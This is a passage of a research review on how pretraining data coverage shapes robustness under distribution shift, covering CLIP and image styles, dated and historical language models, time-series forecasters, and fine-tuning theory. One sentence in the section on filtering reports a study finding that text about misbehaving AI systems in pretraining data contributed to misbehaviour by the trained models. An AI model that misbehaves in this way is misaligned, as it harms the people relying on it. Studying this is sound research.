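- photos of all the classes, and sketches of the 330 classes not set aside;
- photos and the four other domains for all the classes, and sketches of the 330.

The researchers then tested every model on sketches of the 15 test classes, with all 345 classes as possible answers. To show what accuracy was achievable, they included a model with full exposure, which was also trained on sketches of those 15 classes. They repeated this for each of the other domains and kept the datasets for any one test domain about equal in size. The table gives average accuracy over three training runs, in per cent.

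| Training data | Clipart | Infographics | Paintings | Quickdraw | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos only | 20.3 | 11.8 | 34.1 | 0.8 | 19.5 |
| Photos and other domains | 27.4 | 13.6 | 33.8 | 4.8 | 30.1 |
| Photos and part of the test domain | 17.1 | 10.8 | 31.4 | 2.0 | 19.2 |
| Photos, other domains and part of the test domain | 27.6 | 12.7 | 34.6 | 1.7 | 28.1 |
| Full exposure | 36.6 | 18.8 | 41.8 | 51.5 | 44.3 |

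For clipart and sketches, adding the other domains closed a little over 40% of the accuracy gap between training on photos alone and training on every domain. For example, a model trained on photos, paintings and clipart of lions is better at recognising a sketched lion than one trained only on photos, even with no sketches in its training data. Adding the other domains made no difference for paintings, perhaps because paintings are the most like photos. Training on photos alone already gave about four fifths of the accuracy on paintings that training on every domain did.

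Closing the rest of the gap with full exposure took all of the images of the 15 classes in the test domain. As the researchers gradually added these images, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line in every domain except quickdraw.

The benefit of adding a domain also depended on which domains were already in the training data. Sketches and doodles were the most useful domains to add first for clipart. But once the training data included sketches, doodles helped less than paintings or infographics, probably because sketches and doodles are both mostly black outlines.

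### When seeing some sketches is worse than seeing none

Adding part of the test domain to the training data usually didn't improve accuracy. When the rest of the data were photos, adding clipart of the other 330 classes lowered accuracy on the test classes from 20.3% to 17.1%. With the other domains present, most of the differences were too small to distinguish from the variation between training runs, so the safer conclusion is that partial exposure brought no benefit.

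Kempf and colleagues suspected the model was learning a shortcut. If every sketch in training belongs to one of 330 classes, the model is likely to label a sketch of a lion as some other animal from those classes. To check, they replaced the training sketches with sketches of objects outside the 345 possible answers. Accuracy on the 15 test classes rose from 19.2% to 27.1% when the rest of the data were photos, and from 28.1% to 36.9% when the other domains were included. The 36.9% accuracy is about 70% of the way from the accuracy with photos only to the accuracy with full exposure.

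Much of the failure therefore came from a bias toward classes that CLIP had seen in the same style. CLIP could use sketches of unrelated objects to recognise a sketched lion, as long as those objects weren't among the possible answers. Kempf and colleagues suggest that this may also be why the 2023 pruning did so little harm, since the web data still contained sketches of many other things. But developers who use a pretrained model rarely know which classes appeared in which style in its training data, so the bias would be hard to avoid in practice.

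Other studies of new combinations also found that variety in the training data matters. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tested classifiers built on the features of large pretrained models, including CLIP. The classifiers handled new combinations of concepts reliably only after training on a diverse set of other combinations. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) found that, with a fixed number of training images, showing image generators many different combinations helped more than showing them the same ones more often.

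### Why doodles failed

Models that had seen no doodles of the test classes recognised at most 4.8% of doodles from those classes, compared with 51.5% for full exposure. A model trained on doodles of the 330 other classes recognised 50.7% of new doodles from those 330 classes, but what it had learned did not help it recognise doodles of test classes such as lion and banana.

Half of the captions named the style, as in "a doodle of a pizza", which might have encouraged the model to treat doodles as a separate category. To see whether this explained the low accuracy, Kempf and colleagues retrained the model with neutral captions such as "an image of a pizza". The embeddings of doodles then mixed with those of other images, but accuracy on doodles of the test classes fell from 1.7% to 0.7%.

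The researchers then looked at the network's earlier layers. For each class and domain, they identified a circuit, meaning the neurons with the most influence on the answer and the strongest connections between them. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the circuits for doodles scored 0.22 against those of other domains, while the other domains' circuits scored 0.27 against one another. In a separate analysis, models trained on more domains shared more features between styles. For clipart, the overlap was about 7 percentage points higher than in a model trained only on photos.

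They conclude that CLIP can recognise a new combination of object and style if it processes the object in much the same way across styles. This is plausible, but they only measured this similarity alongside accuracy and didn't increase it to see whether accuracy would improve. The 0.05 difference in circuit similarity is also small compared with a near-total failure to recognise doodles.

### How much of the generalisation is an illusion?

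The LAION-Natural results show that CLIP's high scores on sketches are poor evidence that it can handle styles it has never seen. But "illusion" is too strong a word for the ability that remains, since CLIP trained on photos averaged 17.8% on renditions, where random guessing would give less than 1%. Kempf and colleagues also found transfer between styles, and describe CLIP as generalising weakly.

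The 17.8% figure could understate or overstate what a model can learn from photos. Mayilvahanan and colleagues didn't match the objects in LAION-Natural to those in LAION-Rendition, so swapping 13 million images may have worked partly because web drawings show the same objects as the tests, as with the full-exposure models. But unfamiliarity with the objects can't explain the low score, because CLIP trained on photos did well on photos of the same classes.

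Removing drawings from the training data also removes captions with words like "sketch" and "painting". CLIP's standard prompts include descriptions such as "a sketch of a dog", which a model trained only on photos may not have learned to match to images. Ordinary classifiers avoid this problem because they use no text. When Kempf and colleagues trained such classifiers on the same mixtures, adding other domains to photos raised accuracy on sketches from 15.0% to 27.4%. The benefit of varied styles therefore doesn't depend on captions, but missing words could still account for some of the drop on LAION-Natural.

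The domain classifier rejected some photos and accepted some images that weren't photos. On a separate set of web images, 95% of those it accepted as photos were photos, so LAION-Natural may contain up to 3 million other images. If some of them are drawings, a model trained only on photos would score below 17.8%.

However, the strict setting left out the images that were hardest to classify, including photos with drawn elements. Shen and colleagues had found that such in-between images can help a model connect two domains. The result for the random web sample is consistent with this, since it matched the mixture with 13 million renditions to within about a point, although it probably had only 5 to 8 million clear ones. At least a quarter of its images were ambiguous, and some of those may have compensated for the smaller number of clear renditions.

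The largest uncertainty is whether these results hold at larger scales. The ratio of 0.4 held over a fourteenfold range of dataset sizes, but even the original CLIP had about seven times as much data as the largest of these models, and newer models have trained on many billions of pairs. Kempf and colleagues tested base datasets of up to about 10 million images, and adding other domains helped less with the largest one. They attribute this partly to the many sketches and clipart images already in that dataset. Even the "photos only" model trained on it was 48.3% accurate on sketches. As web datasets grow, it becomes harder to find a common style that is missing from the training data.

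Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, responded to that difficulty by inventing six distortions that the web is unlikely to contain. Two of the researchers had also worked on LAION-Natural. The team rebuilt photos as mosaics of other pictures, broke them into bent vertical lines or covered them with stickers, and asked people and models to sort the results into 16 classes. The best models roughly matched the best of 19 people on three of the distortions and clearly beat them on the other three. A few years earlier, people had been far better than models at recognizing distorted images.

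If the distortions were new to the models, familiarity is unlikely to explain the models' success on them. But the researchers didn't remove anything from the training data, so they had only indirect evidence that the distortions were new. On a standard measure of distance between sets of images, the distorted photos were about 70 from LAION, compared with about 40 for an older benchmark of blurred and noisy photos. The researchers also point out that the new distortions are harder for models, which is weaker evidence because an image can be both familiar and hard.

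The task also differs from recognising a sketch, because a photo covered in stickers still has patches of real fur and grass. The researchers suspect that models use the background. Exposure to the distortions helped here too. Fine-tuning one large CLIP model on them raised its accuracy from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics.

### Satellite images and medical scans

Sketches are easy to find on the web, but many specialised kinds of image are not. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports that models pretrained on web data performed very well under changes of visual style. But the best of them reached only 39.7% on cooking actions filmed from the cook's point of view, compared with 59.8% for a standard model trained on the task. The web models were not trained on the task, so gaps in the web data may explain only part of the difference.

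Continent is a misleading way to define a domain for satellite images. In *Pretrain Where?*, Kaur, Purohit and colleagues (2026) pretrained the same model separately on 700,000 images from each of six continents, and on an equal mix of all six. They then trained a linear classifier on fewer than 5,000 labelled images. African images were not the best pretraining data for classifying African images, so covering the right continent was not what mattered most.

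Instead, pretraining on European images worked best almost everywhere. In classifying land use around the world, it gave 33% accuracy, compared with 23% for the global mix, 15% for African images and 12% for no pretraining. North America was the only continent where pretraining on local images beat pretraining on European ones. The order was the same with full fine-tuning, where European images gave 66% and the global mix 54%.

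Kaur and colleagues looked for a kind of diversity that would explain the ranking. Across ten pretraining datasets, performance had a correlation of only 0.42 with how evenly the images were spread over continents, but 0.84 with the variety of pixel values within each image. Images from Europe scored highest on this second measure and those from Africa lowest, so a typical European image may give the model more to learn from. Ten datasets are too few to be sure, and European images may differ in other ways that matter.

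This doesn't contradict the results on sketches. Roads and fields look similar on many continents, so European images may cover much of what an African image contains. The labelled images also came from the same regions as the test images, so the experiment shows how useful the pretrained features were rather than robustness, meaning how well a classifier performs when its inputs change.

The type of image used for pretraining seems to matter more in medicine. *From pre-training to downstream performance* (2026) reports that chest X-ray models did better after pretraining on images of a closely matching type. Pretraining on a different type of medical image could produce a worse model than pretraining on ImageNet. The paper suggests this is because further training on mismatched medical images made models forget what they had learned before.

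Models can still handle smaller shifts. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) presents a brain-scan model that also worked on diffusion-weighted MRI, which shows how water moves through tissue and was absent from its pretraining data. The type of image was new, but the pretraining data already covered the anatomy. *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (2026) describes a competition in which some pretrained models, adapted with a few labelled scans from another continent, beat supervised models trained on scans from the test domain.

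However, more images of the same general kind may not be enough. *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* (2026) compares how well models judge the similarity of tissue images from different sources. Specialised models trained on more than 100 million image tiles did no better than those trained on far fewer, and cheap general-purpose language models that accept images beat them. The paper suggests this is because the specialised models' training may not teach them to separate the biology from differences in how laboratories prepare slides. The comparison uses already trained models that differ in many ways, so it can't confirm that explanation.

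## Language models and forecasters tested beyond their data

Language models train on so much text that it is even harder to find a subject missing from their data than a style of image missing from an image model's data. But a dataset can't contain text written after it was collected, so every language model in use faces at least one shift that its pretraining data can't fully cover.

### How quickly web text dates

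In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) divided three large collections of web text by year, going back to 2013. They trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of each collection, using about 8.2 billion tokens each time, and tested it on text from other years.

They measured loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Text from some years is harder to predict for any model, so they compared each model with one trained on the test year itself:

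excess loss = L(s, t) − L(t, t),

where L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on year s. Suppose that a model trained on text from 2015 has a loss of 3.1 on text from 2020, and a model trained on text from 2020 has a loss of 3.0. The excess loss is 0.1, so the older model typically gives the right token about 10% less probability.

In all three collections, excess loss was lowest for neighbouring years and grew smoothly as the years got further apart. It was also higher when a model trained on earlier text predicted later text than the other way round. Thomas and colleagues say only that this makes sense because time runs in one direction. A likely reason is that later text covers much of the earlier period, while earlier text can't cover later events such as the COVID-19 pandemic. People in 2020 still wrote about the events of 2014, and a crawler in 2020 also collected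 pages that had been online for years.

Changes in how the text was gathered may also contribute. In 2017, Common Crawl, the source of all three collections, began visiting more of the web. The number of websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. Models trained on later years therefore learned from a wider range of sites, which could improve their performance on earlier text even if people's writing had not changed.

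Training on more years of text didn't always improve predictions of later text. With the length of training fixed, models trained on only the latest five years usually predicted the next year's web text and medical abstracts better than models trained on all earlier years. There was no clear difference for scientific preprints. Adding old text can apparently reduce the benefit of recent text, much as adding one source of captioned images reduced the benefit of another in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues.

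A model with a higher loss on newer text doesn't necessarily do worse on every newer task. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020, and both did better on the later articles. Both did worse on later papers in a task that involved matching citations to scientific papers. All of this material was older than the models, so a text's date must affect difficulty for reasons other than whether the text is newer than the training data.

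### A language model that stops in 1930

Most of the language stays the same over a decade. To create a much larger gap, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and case law (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They also trained a twin with the same architecture and amount of computation on modern web text.

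Levine and colleagues tested talkie on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. They measured surprisal, the number of bits per byte that talkie needed to encode the descriptions. An increase of 0.2 bits per byte makes a 100-byte description 2²⁰, or about a million, times less probable under the model. Surprisal rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

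*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models predict descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Several historical models, including the paper's own TypewriterLM, whose training data ends in 1913, assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after their cutoffs. Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, showed much less change over time, so the drop comes mostly from the historical models' lack of later training data, not from recent events being harder for any model to predict. The test can't separate the effect of unexpected events from that of unfamiliar words such as "television".

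On standard benchmarks, talkie did about as well as its twin at core language understanding and working with numbers, but worse on knowledge questions. Removing the ones that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

The rest of the gap is weak evidence about unfamiliar inputs, because the twins' data differ in more than their dates. All of talkie's text came from paper, and the software that transcribed it made many mistakes. In a separate experiment, models trained on old texts transcribed by conventional software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. The old text also covers a different mix of subjects. So although the twins were trained with the same amount of computation, they didn't have equal opportunities to learn, even about things known in 1930.

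Some information from after the cutoff also reaches talkie, which can give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, even though Levine and colleagues call such models "contamination-free by construction". A smaller version could describe Franklin D. Roosevelt's legislation as president. Such information can come from misdated documents, or from old books with modern introductions and footnotes. Adapting the model to conversation was another source of modern influence, because a modern language model graded its answers. After that training, the smaller version tended to answer in lists.

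Luo and colleagues took more precautions. They removed library stamps and web addresses from their texts. The answers they used to adapt TypewriterLM to conversation could contain only words from a historical source passage and a short list of function words. The table compares TypewriterLM with talkie and two models trained on modern text. Both tests are multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

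| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easier school science questions (ARC-Easy) | Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 65.9% |

GPT-2 XL performs nearly as well as talkie with about an eighth of the parameters. The models also differ in the amount and quality of their training text, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the missing years. Luo and colleagues also note that a model's unfamiliarity with modern language can look like poor reasoning on such benchmarks.

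Historical models don't always outperform modern ones, even on questions about the past. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well language models represent earlier periods. When models had to assign probabilities to given answers, talkie did best in every category because it models the style of the period well. When they had to write their own answers, the conversational version of talkie scored 22.6% on knowledge questions, against 98.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, a modern Google model. Qwen2.5 7B, a small model trained on modern text, scored 25.5%, so talkie's low score may have more to do with its general ability than with the age of its data.

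### Learning from examples in the prompt

Python appeared sixty years after talkie's cutoff, which makes it a good test of whether a model can learn something new from a few examples. Levine and colleagues gave a standard programming test, HumanEval, to pairs of models at increasing scales, one trained on old text and the other on the web. Each prompt included some randomly chosen Python functions as examples. A problem counted as solved if any of a model's 100 attempts was correct. This rule is generous, because a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would solve the problem 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

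The models trained on old text did far worse than those trained on the web, which contains a lot of code, but they improved slowly and steadily with scale. All their correct solutions were either one-line programs, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to an example in the prompt.

For its most interesting solution, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and had to write the function that decodes it. It reproduced the encoding line with a minus sign in place of a plus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. They may be right, and talkie could have learned about both ciphers and subtraction from books of its period. But the edit is a single character, and a model that copies an example with small random changes might also produce it in 100 attempts. The number of those attempts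 that contained the minus sign would be more informative than one success.

Python is also less foreign to talkie than its release date suggests. Words such as "return", "if" and "for" are ordinary English, the examples show the notation, and the easiest problems need only arithmetic. The test therefore mostly involves familiar operations written in a new notation.

In a later experiment, ricdomolm, a developer on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, gave talkie and its twin far more than a few examples, fine-tuning both on 100,000 records of software engineering work. ricdomolm reports in *talkie-1930-coder* that talkie then fixed 4.48% of 446 real software problems and its twin fixed 5.75%. The difference is about six problems, little more than the variation between runs of the same model. This is weak evidence that pretraining on the web gave the twin almost no advantage, because both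 models failed at least 94% of the time, which left little room for a difference to show, and after that much fine-tuning neither model was facing unfamiliar code.

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, studied learning from prompts using numbers instead of words, which let them control exactly what the training data covered. They trained transformers on sequences of inputs x and outputs f(x), drawing the functions f from a mixture of families such as straight-line functions and sine waves. When prompted with examples of a new function from one of these families, the model could usually identify the family and predict the next output about as well as a model trained on that family alone.

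The models did much worse on functions outside the mixture. One test added a straight-line function and a sine wave together in varying proportions. Predictions were good when one dominated and poor when both contributed substantially. The model had learned both kinds of function, but it predicted as if each prompt came from only one of them.

The model clearly failed to combine familiar parts, and the researchers knew exactly what it had seen in training. This result doesn't show that every transformer must fail in this way. The training data contained no sums of functions from different families, so a model that always picked one family could do very well in training. Natural text, in contrast, constantly combines ideas from different subjects.

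### A later test set and a new domain

Forecasting offers a cleaner way to keep test data out of pretraining, because models can be tested on measurements made after their release. Companies now pretrain forecasting models on large collections of time series (measurements repeated at regular intervals), then apply them to new series without further fitting. In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested six such models on observations from 2026, recorded after all six had been released. They compared these models with four classical statistical methods and three models trained separately on each dataset.

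Their main measure of error is MASE. It divides a method's average error by the average error that a naive forecast made on the earlier data:

MASE = (mean of |forecast − actual value|) / (mean of |xₜ − xₜ₋ₘ|).

The naive forecast repeats the value from m steps before. For daily data m is 7, so the forecast for next Tuesday is this Tuesday's value. The table gives the lowest MASE among methods of each type, and lower is better.

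| Data | Classical | Trained on the dataset | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views, daily | 0.928 | 0.870 | 0.689 |
| Wikipedia page views, weekly | 1.499 | 1.202 | 1.073 |
| Wikipedia page views, monthly | 0.746 | 0.786 | 0.620 |
| Weather, hourly | 1.191 | 1.093 | 1.043 |
| Air quality, hourly | 1.024 | 0.903 | 0.895 |
| Electricity, hourly | 1.045 | 1.227 | 1.155 |
| Exchange rates, daily | 2.405 | 2.539 | 2.390 |

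When the methods were ranked on individual series, pretrained models came first in five of the seven groups. A classical method came first on electricity, though some pretrained models were statistically tied with it. On exchange rates, none of the thirteen methods was reliably better than any other, including the naive forecast.

The biggest gain was on weekly Wikipedia page views, where the best pretrained model had 28% lower error than the best classical method. Networks trained on each dataset were harder to beat, but the gains on Wikipedia were still 11% to 21% over the best alternative of either kind. The gain shrank to about 5% on weather and about 1% on air quality.

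Moghadasi and Ghaderi first considered whether pretraining helps most on series that have a regular cycle or are noisy, but neither property matched the gains. Pretraining helped on Wikipedia page views, which had almost no measurable seasonal pattern, but not on exchange rates, which were just as irregular.

The pretraining data offered a better explanation of the results. TimesFM, a family of forecasting models from Google, had trained on roughly 100 billion measurements of Wikipedia page views up to late 2023, and the test used the same kind of data from 2026. The training data could not have included any of the test observations, but it covered their domain extensively. A later test set rules out sample contamination but not domain contamination, to use the terms Mayilvahanan and colleagues applied to images.

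The researchers ranked the six models against one another on every series to check whether Wikipedia data suits pretrained models in general. TimesFM models ranked 0.53 places better than Amazon's Chronos models on Wikipedia data, but only 0.09 places better on all other data. Both families forecast the same series, so the difficulty of the series can't explain the difference.

The effect is small, however. A rank correlation of 0.13 means that if one Wikipedia series and one from another domain were picked at random, TimesFM's lead over Chronos would be larger on the Wikipedia series about 56% of the time. The p-value is below 0.00001, but its calculation assumes that the 2,254 series are independent evidence, while the argument rests on comparing one familiar domain with four others. TimesFM could instead be better at page views because its design suits sudden bursts of interest. Moghadasi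 and Ghaderi call the result an association rather than a demonstrated mechanism.

The electricity results fit their explanation poorly. They note that every pretraining corpus includes a well-known collection of electricity data from 2016 to 2018, yet electricity was the only group in which a classical method ranked first. Those older data may be too few, or too unlike the Danish grid data in the test, to provide good coverage. Or power grid cycles may be so regular that pretraining can improve little on a simple method. Settling this would require training the same forecaster with and without page views, or with and without electricity data.

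Pretrained forecasters were also overconfident. The ranges meant to contain 80% of later values contained less than that for every pretrained model, and only about 71% for the worst. The models were roughly as overconfident on Wikipedia as elsewhere, so familiarity with a domain improved their forecasts but did not make their uncertainty estimates reliable.

### Known facts in unfamiliar sentences

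A language model may be trained on a fact many times and still fail to produce it in a new context. This is hard to study in real text because common facts also tend to appear in more varied sentences. *Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025) used an artificial language to separate how often a fact appears from how varied its sentences are.

Each fact in this language is a pair of tokens, like a country and its capital. Each sentence pattern, or template, determines where the two tokens go and which filler tokens surround them. The researchers used 100 facts and 10 templates, and varied how many templates each fact appeared in during training, from one to nine. They then gave small transformers the first half of a sentence that paired a fact with a template it had never appeared in, and checked whether they completed the fact correctly. Every fact and every template appeared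 about equally often in all versions of the training data, and only the combinations of facts and templates changed.

In one version, the templates had the same filler but put the facts in different positions. Models that had seen each fact in only one or two templates recalled it almost perfectly in those templates but made severe errors in new ones. More training didn't help. In another version, the filler varied but the facts always came in the same two positions. Low variety then only slightly delayed learning, because the model could locate the fact by its position.

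High variety also slowed the models' learning of the facts, even in familiar templates. After 3,000 training steps, a moderate number of templates gave the best recall in new ones. By 16,000 steps, the models with the most varied data had caught up. Testing early in training could therefore lead a developer to choose data that are too uniform.

Behnia and colleagues also traced the source of the failure. They took a model trained on varied data and retrained only its last layer on data where each fact appeared in a single template. The model then recalled the facts perfectly in new templates. The uniform data were therefore enough for learning the facts, provided the model already represented facts separately from the sentences around them. When the researchers also trained the rest of the network on the uniform data, performance fell.

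These networks are tiny, with four layers, and real sentences don't divide neatly into facts and filler. But the experiment shows why counting mentions of a fact can be a poor measure of coverage. A fact that appears a thousand times in the same sentence may be less useful to a model than one that appears a hundred times in different sentences.

### Filtering a subject out of the text

Developers sometimes remove a subject from pretraining text for safety, which also lets researchers test what a model loses without that text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. The models trained without this text knew much less about the subject, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. Further training on up to 300 million tokens about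 the missing subject did not fully restore the knowledge.

The filtered models were still trained on plenty of other science, but it did not make up for the missing details. This is unsurprising for experimental facts, since no one can work out the result of a particular laboratory procedure just by reasoning about cells. However, the models could use the missing information when it was in the prompt, so their ability to use technical text carried over to a subject that the filter had mostly removed.

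talkie's results have a similar pattern. It lagged on knowledge and did about as well as its twin at understanding language. For a developer, this makes a gap in facts less worrying than a gap in skills, as long as the system can look up what it lacks. A model that answers from memory about last month's election has no such remedy, and may not recognise that it needs one.

Filtering can also change how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of the same size on data with different amounts of text about AI systems, including ones that misbehave. They found that such text contributed to misbehaviour by the models themselves. Anyone who removes text about a subject should therefore test the model's behaviour as well as its answers to questions about that subject.

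### What new mathematical proofs show

By late 2026, AI models were solving famous problems in mathematics that had no published solution. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answer to many hard problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof uses a completely new construction.

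Such results rule out the idea that language models only repeat solutions from their training data, because a model can't have memorised a proof that didn't exist when it was trained. They also show that the failures of the small transformers Yadlowsky and colleagues studied don't set a limit for much larger models with far more varied training.

But training data can cover a problem well even if no solution has been published. Mathematicians had been writing about the Unique Games Conjecture for more than twenty years, so a large model's training data probably include its definitions, many partial results and the standard techniques of the field. A new construction may combine these in a way that no one had tried. This is a harder kind of compositional generalisation than recognising a sketch of a lion, but it doesn't show what the model would do if the techniques were missing from its data.

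After pretraining, developers also train models on mathematical problems, often by rewarding correct answers. During this training, a model may work through a huge number of its own attempts, none of which appear in any collection of web text. Outsiders who see only a finished proof can't tell which steps came from papers, which from this later training, and which were new.

Proofs also differ from most tasks where robustness matters, because people and software can check them. A model can fail on many problems and still produce one celebrated proof, whereas a model that reads scans from a new hospital has to be right about nearly every patient, usually with no quick way to check its answers. The hardest problem a model can solve is therefore a poor guide to its average accuracy under a shift.

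A stronger test would leave the relevant mathematics or science out of the training data and check whether a model could rediscover it. Levine and colleagues suggest testing historical models on ideas that appeared after their training cutoffs, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. They also cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

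Larger historical models may make such tests feasible. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. They would need much better filters, because a single modern footnote explaining Einstein's equations could spoil the experiment.

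## When the new inputs are covered and the model still fails

Web images include plenty of cats on lawns and dogs on sofas, but pretraining on them doesn't ensure that a model will classify them correctly. The labels may still favour the wrong rule, and fine-tuning may damage features that would have worked.

### Inputs the labelled data could have contained

Cohen-Wang and colleagues call a shift in-support if all its inputs could reasonably have come from the reference distribution, and out-of-support if some could not. Suppose 90% of the labelled cats are indoors and 90% of the labelled dogs are outdoors. A shift to mostly outdoor cats is in-support, since the labelled data already include a few. A shift from day photos to night photos is out-of-support.

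To explain why pretraining helps so unevenly, one study compared 78 ImageNet models trained from scratch with 55 pretrained models fine-tuned on ImageNet. On ImageNet-Sketch, some pretrained models had high effective robustness, meaning they scored well above models trained from scratch with the same ImageNet accuracy. On ImageNet-V2, which closely imitates ImageNet, no pretrained model's effective robustness exceeded 1.80 percentage points. The largest pretrained model had a billion parameters and was trained on two billion image-text pairs, so the small gains probably weren't due to a lack of scale.

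### Why the starting weights matter only outside the labelled data

Their explanation starts from logistic regression, a one-layer classifier. It gives an input x the score w·x, where w is a list of weights, and converts the score into a probability of "cat", 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x)). With y = 1 for cats and y = −1 for dogs, training minimises the loss

L(w) = Σ log(1 + e^(−y(w·x))),

summed over the labelled examples. Gradient descent starts from some initial weights, either random or pretrained, and repeats the update

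w ← w + η · Σ y · x / (1 + e^(y(w·x))),

where η sets the size of each step.

Each term in the update is a multiple of a labelled input x. The updates can therefore move w only within the subspace that the labelled inputs span, and the part of w perpendicular to that subspace keeps its initial value forever. Within the subspace, the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, w_ref. Gradient descent reaches that point from any start if the steps are small enough. The final weights are therefore

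w_final = w_ref + (the part of w_initial perpendicular to the labelled inputs).

The second term adds nothing to the score for any input inside the subspace, so pretraining can change the classifier's answers only on inputs that lie at least partly outside the subspace.

An invented example with two features shows both cases. The first feature, x₁, is 1 for an animal on a sofa and −1 for one on a lawn. The second, x₂, is the colour the animal's eyes reflect in a camera flash, 1 for green (cats) and −1 for red (dogs). All the labelled photos were taken in daytime without flash, so x₂ is always 0 in them. Cats make up 80% of the sofa photos, and dogs make up 80% of the lawn photos.

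The average update to w₁ is η · (0.8 − p), where p is the probability of "cat" that the classifier gives to an animal on a sofa. Training stops when p = 0.8, which happens at w₁ = log 4, or about 1.39. A classifier trained from scratch might start at (0, 0) and end at (1.39, 0). A pretrained one might start at (−0.5, 2), with a small weight linking sofas to dogs and a large weight on eye reflections, and end at (1.39, 2). The table gives the probability of "cat" for four photos of cats.

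| Photo of a cat | (x₁, x₂) | Trained from scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a sofa by day | (1, 0) | 80% | 80% |
| On a lawn by day | (−1, 0) | 20% | 20% |
| On a sofa at night | (1, 1) | 80% | 97% |
| On a lawn at night | (−1, 1) | 20% | 65% |

Pretraining helps the classifier recognise the cat on the lawn at night, but not the same cat by day. If dogs instead make up 80% of the sofa photos and cats 80% of the lawn photos, the daytime accuracy of both classifiers falls from 80% to 20%.

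The theorem assumes that the loss has a minimum, but it has none if a straight boundary perfectly separates the labelled cats from the dogs. If every sofa photo showed a cat and every lawn photo a dog, w₁ would keep growing. Once it passed 2, the pretrained classifier would also misclassify the cat on the lawn at night. Large networks often fit all their training labels, so this assumption matters in practice. They also have many layers, and changing one layer can alter how the network handles inputs unlike any in the labelled data.

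### Artificial and natural shifts

To see whether the same pattern holds in deep networks, Cohen-Wang and colleagues altered ImageNet in four ways. They fine-tuned CLIP and another pretrained image model on each version and compared them with the same kind of network trained from scratch.

| Shift | Labelled photos | Shifted photos | Type | Effective robustness from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
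| Misleading tint | Half have their class's own tint, half a random one | All have a random tint | In-support | Close to zero |
| Class frequencies | Half of the classes supply 20% of the photos | Those classes supply 80% | In-support | Close to zero |
| New tint | No tint | All have a random tint | Out-of-support | Substantial |
| Upside down | Upright | Upside down | Out-of-support | Substantial |

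The two tint experiments make an especially good comparison because their shifted photos have the same kind of tint and only the labelled photos differ. The difficulty of random tints therefore can't explain why pretraining helped in one and failed in the other. The experiments test the effect of the labelled data's support, but they don't vary how many tinted or upside-down photos the pretraining data contained, so they don't show how much coverage pretraining needs.

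For natural shifts, the researchers sorted the test images by their estimated density ratio between the reference and shifted distributions. In ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, pretraining increased effective robustness much more on images unlike any in ImageNet than on those that could have come from it. The difference remained when they reweighted the images to make the two groups equally difficult.

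But only 162 of about 50,900 sketches and 588 of 30,000 renditions were in-support. With 162 images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

The method classed 8,080 of ImageNet-V2's 10,000 images as out-of-support, yet pretraining gave almost no effective robustness on them. Those images look much the same as the rest. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that models lose accuracy on ImageNet-V2 because its images are harder, not because they are a new kind of image. The classifier used to estimate the density ratio may also have detected differences in how the datasets were collected. In either case, pretraining may not help on images that this method labels out-of-support.

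### Correcting the labelled data

If pretraining and corrections for biased labels address different failures, a developer should gain by using both. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on FMoW, a dataset of satellite images, where a model must handle images from later years and perform well in regions with few labelled images. They used pretraining to handle the change in years. They used Deep Feature Reweighting to correct for the imbalance between regions, retraining only the last layer on data weighted to give every region equal influence.

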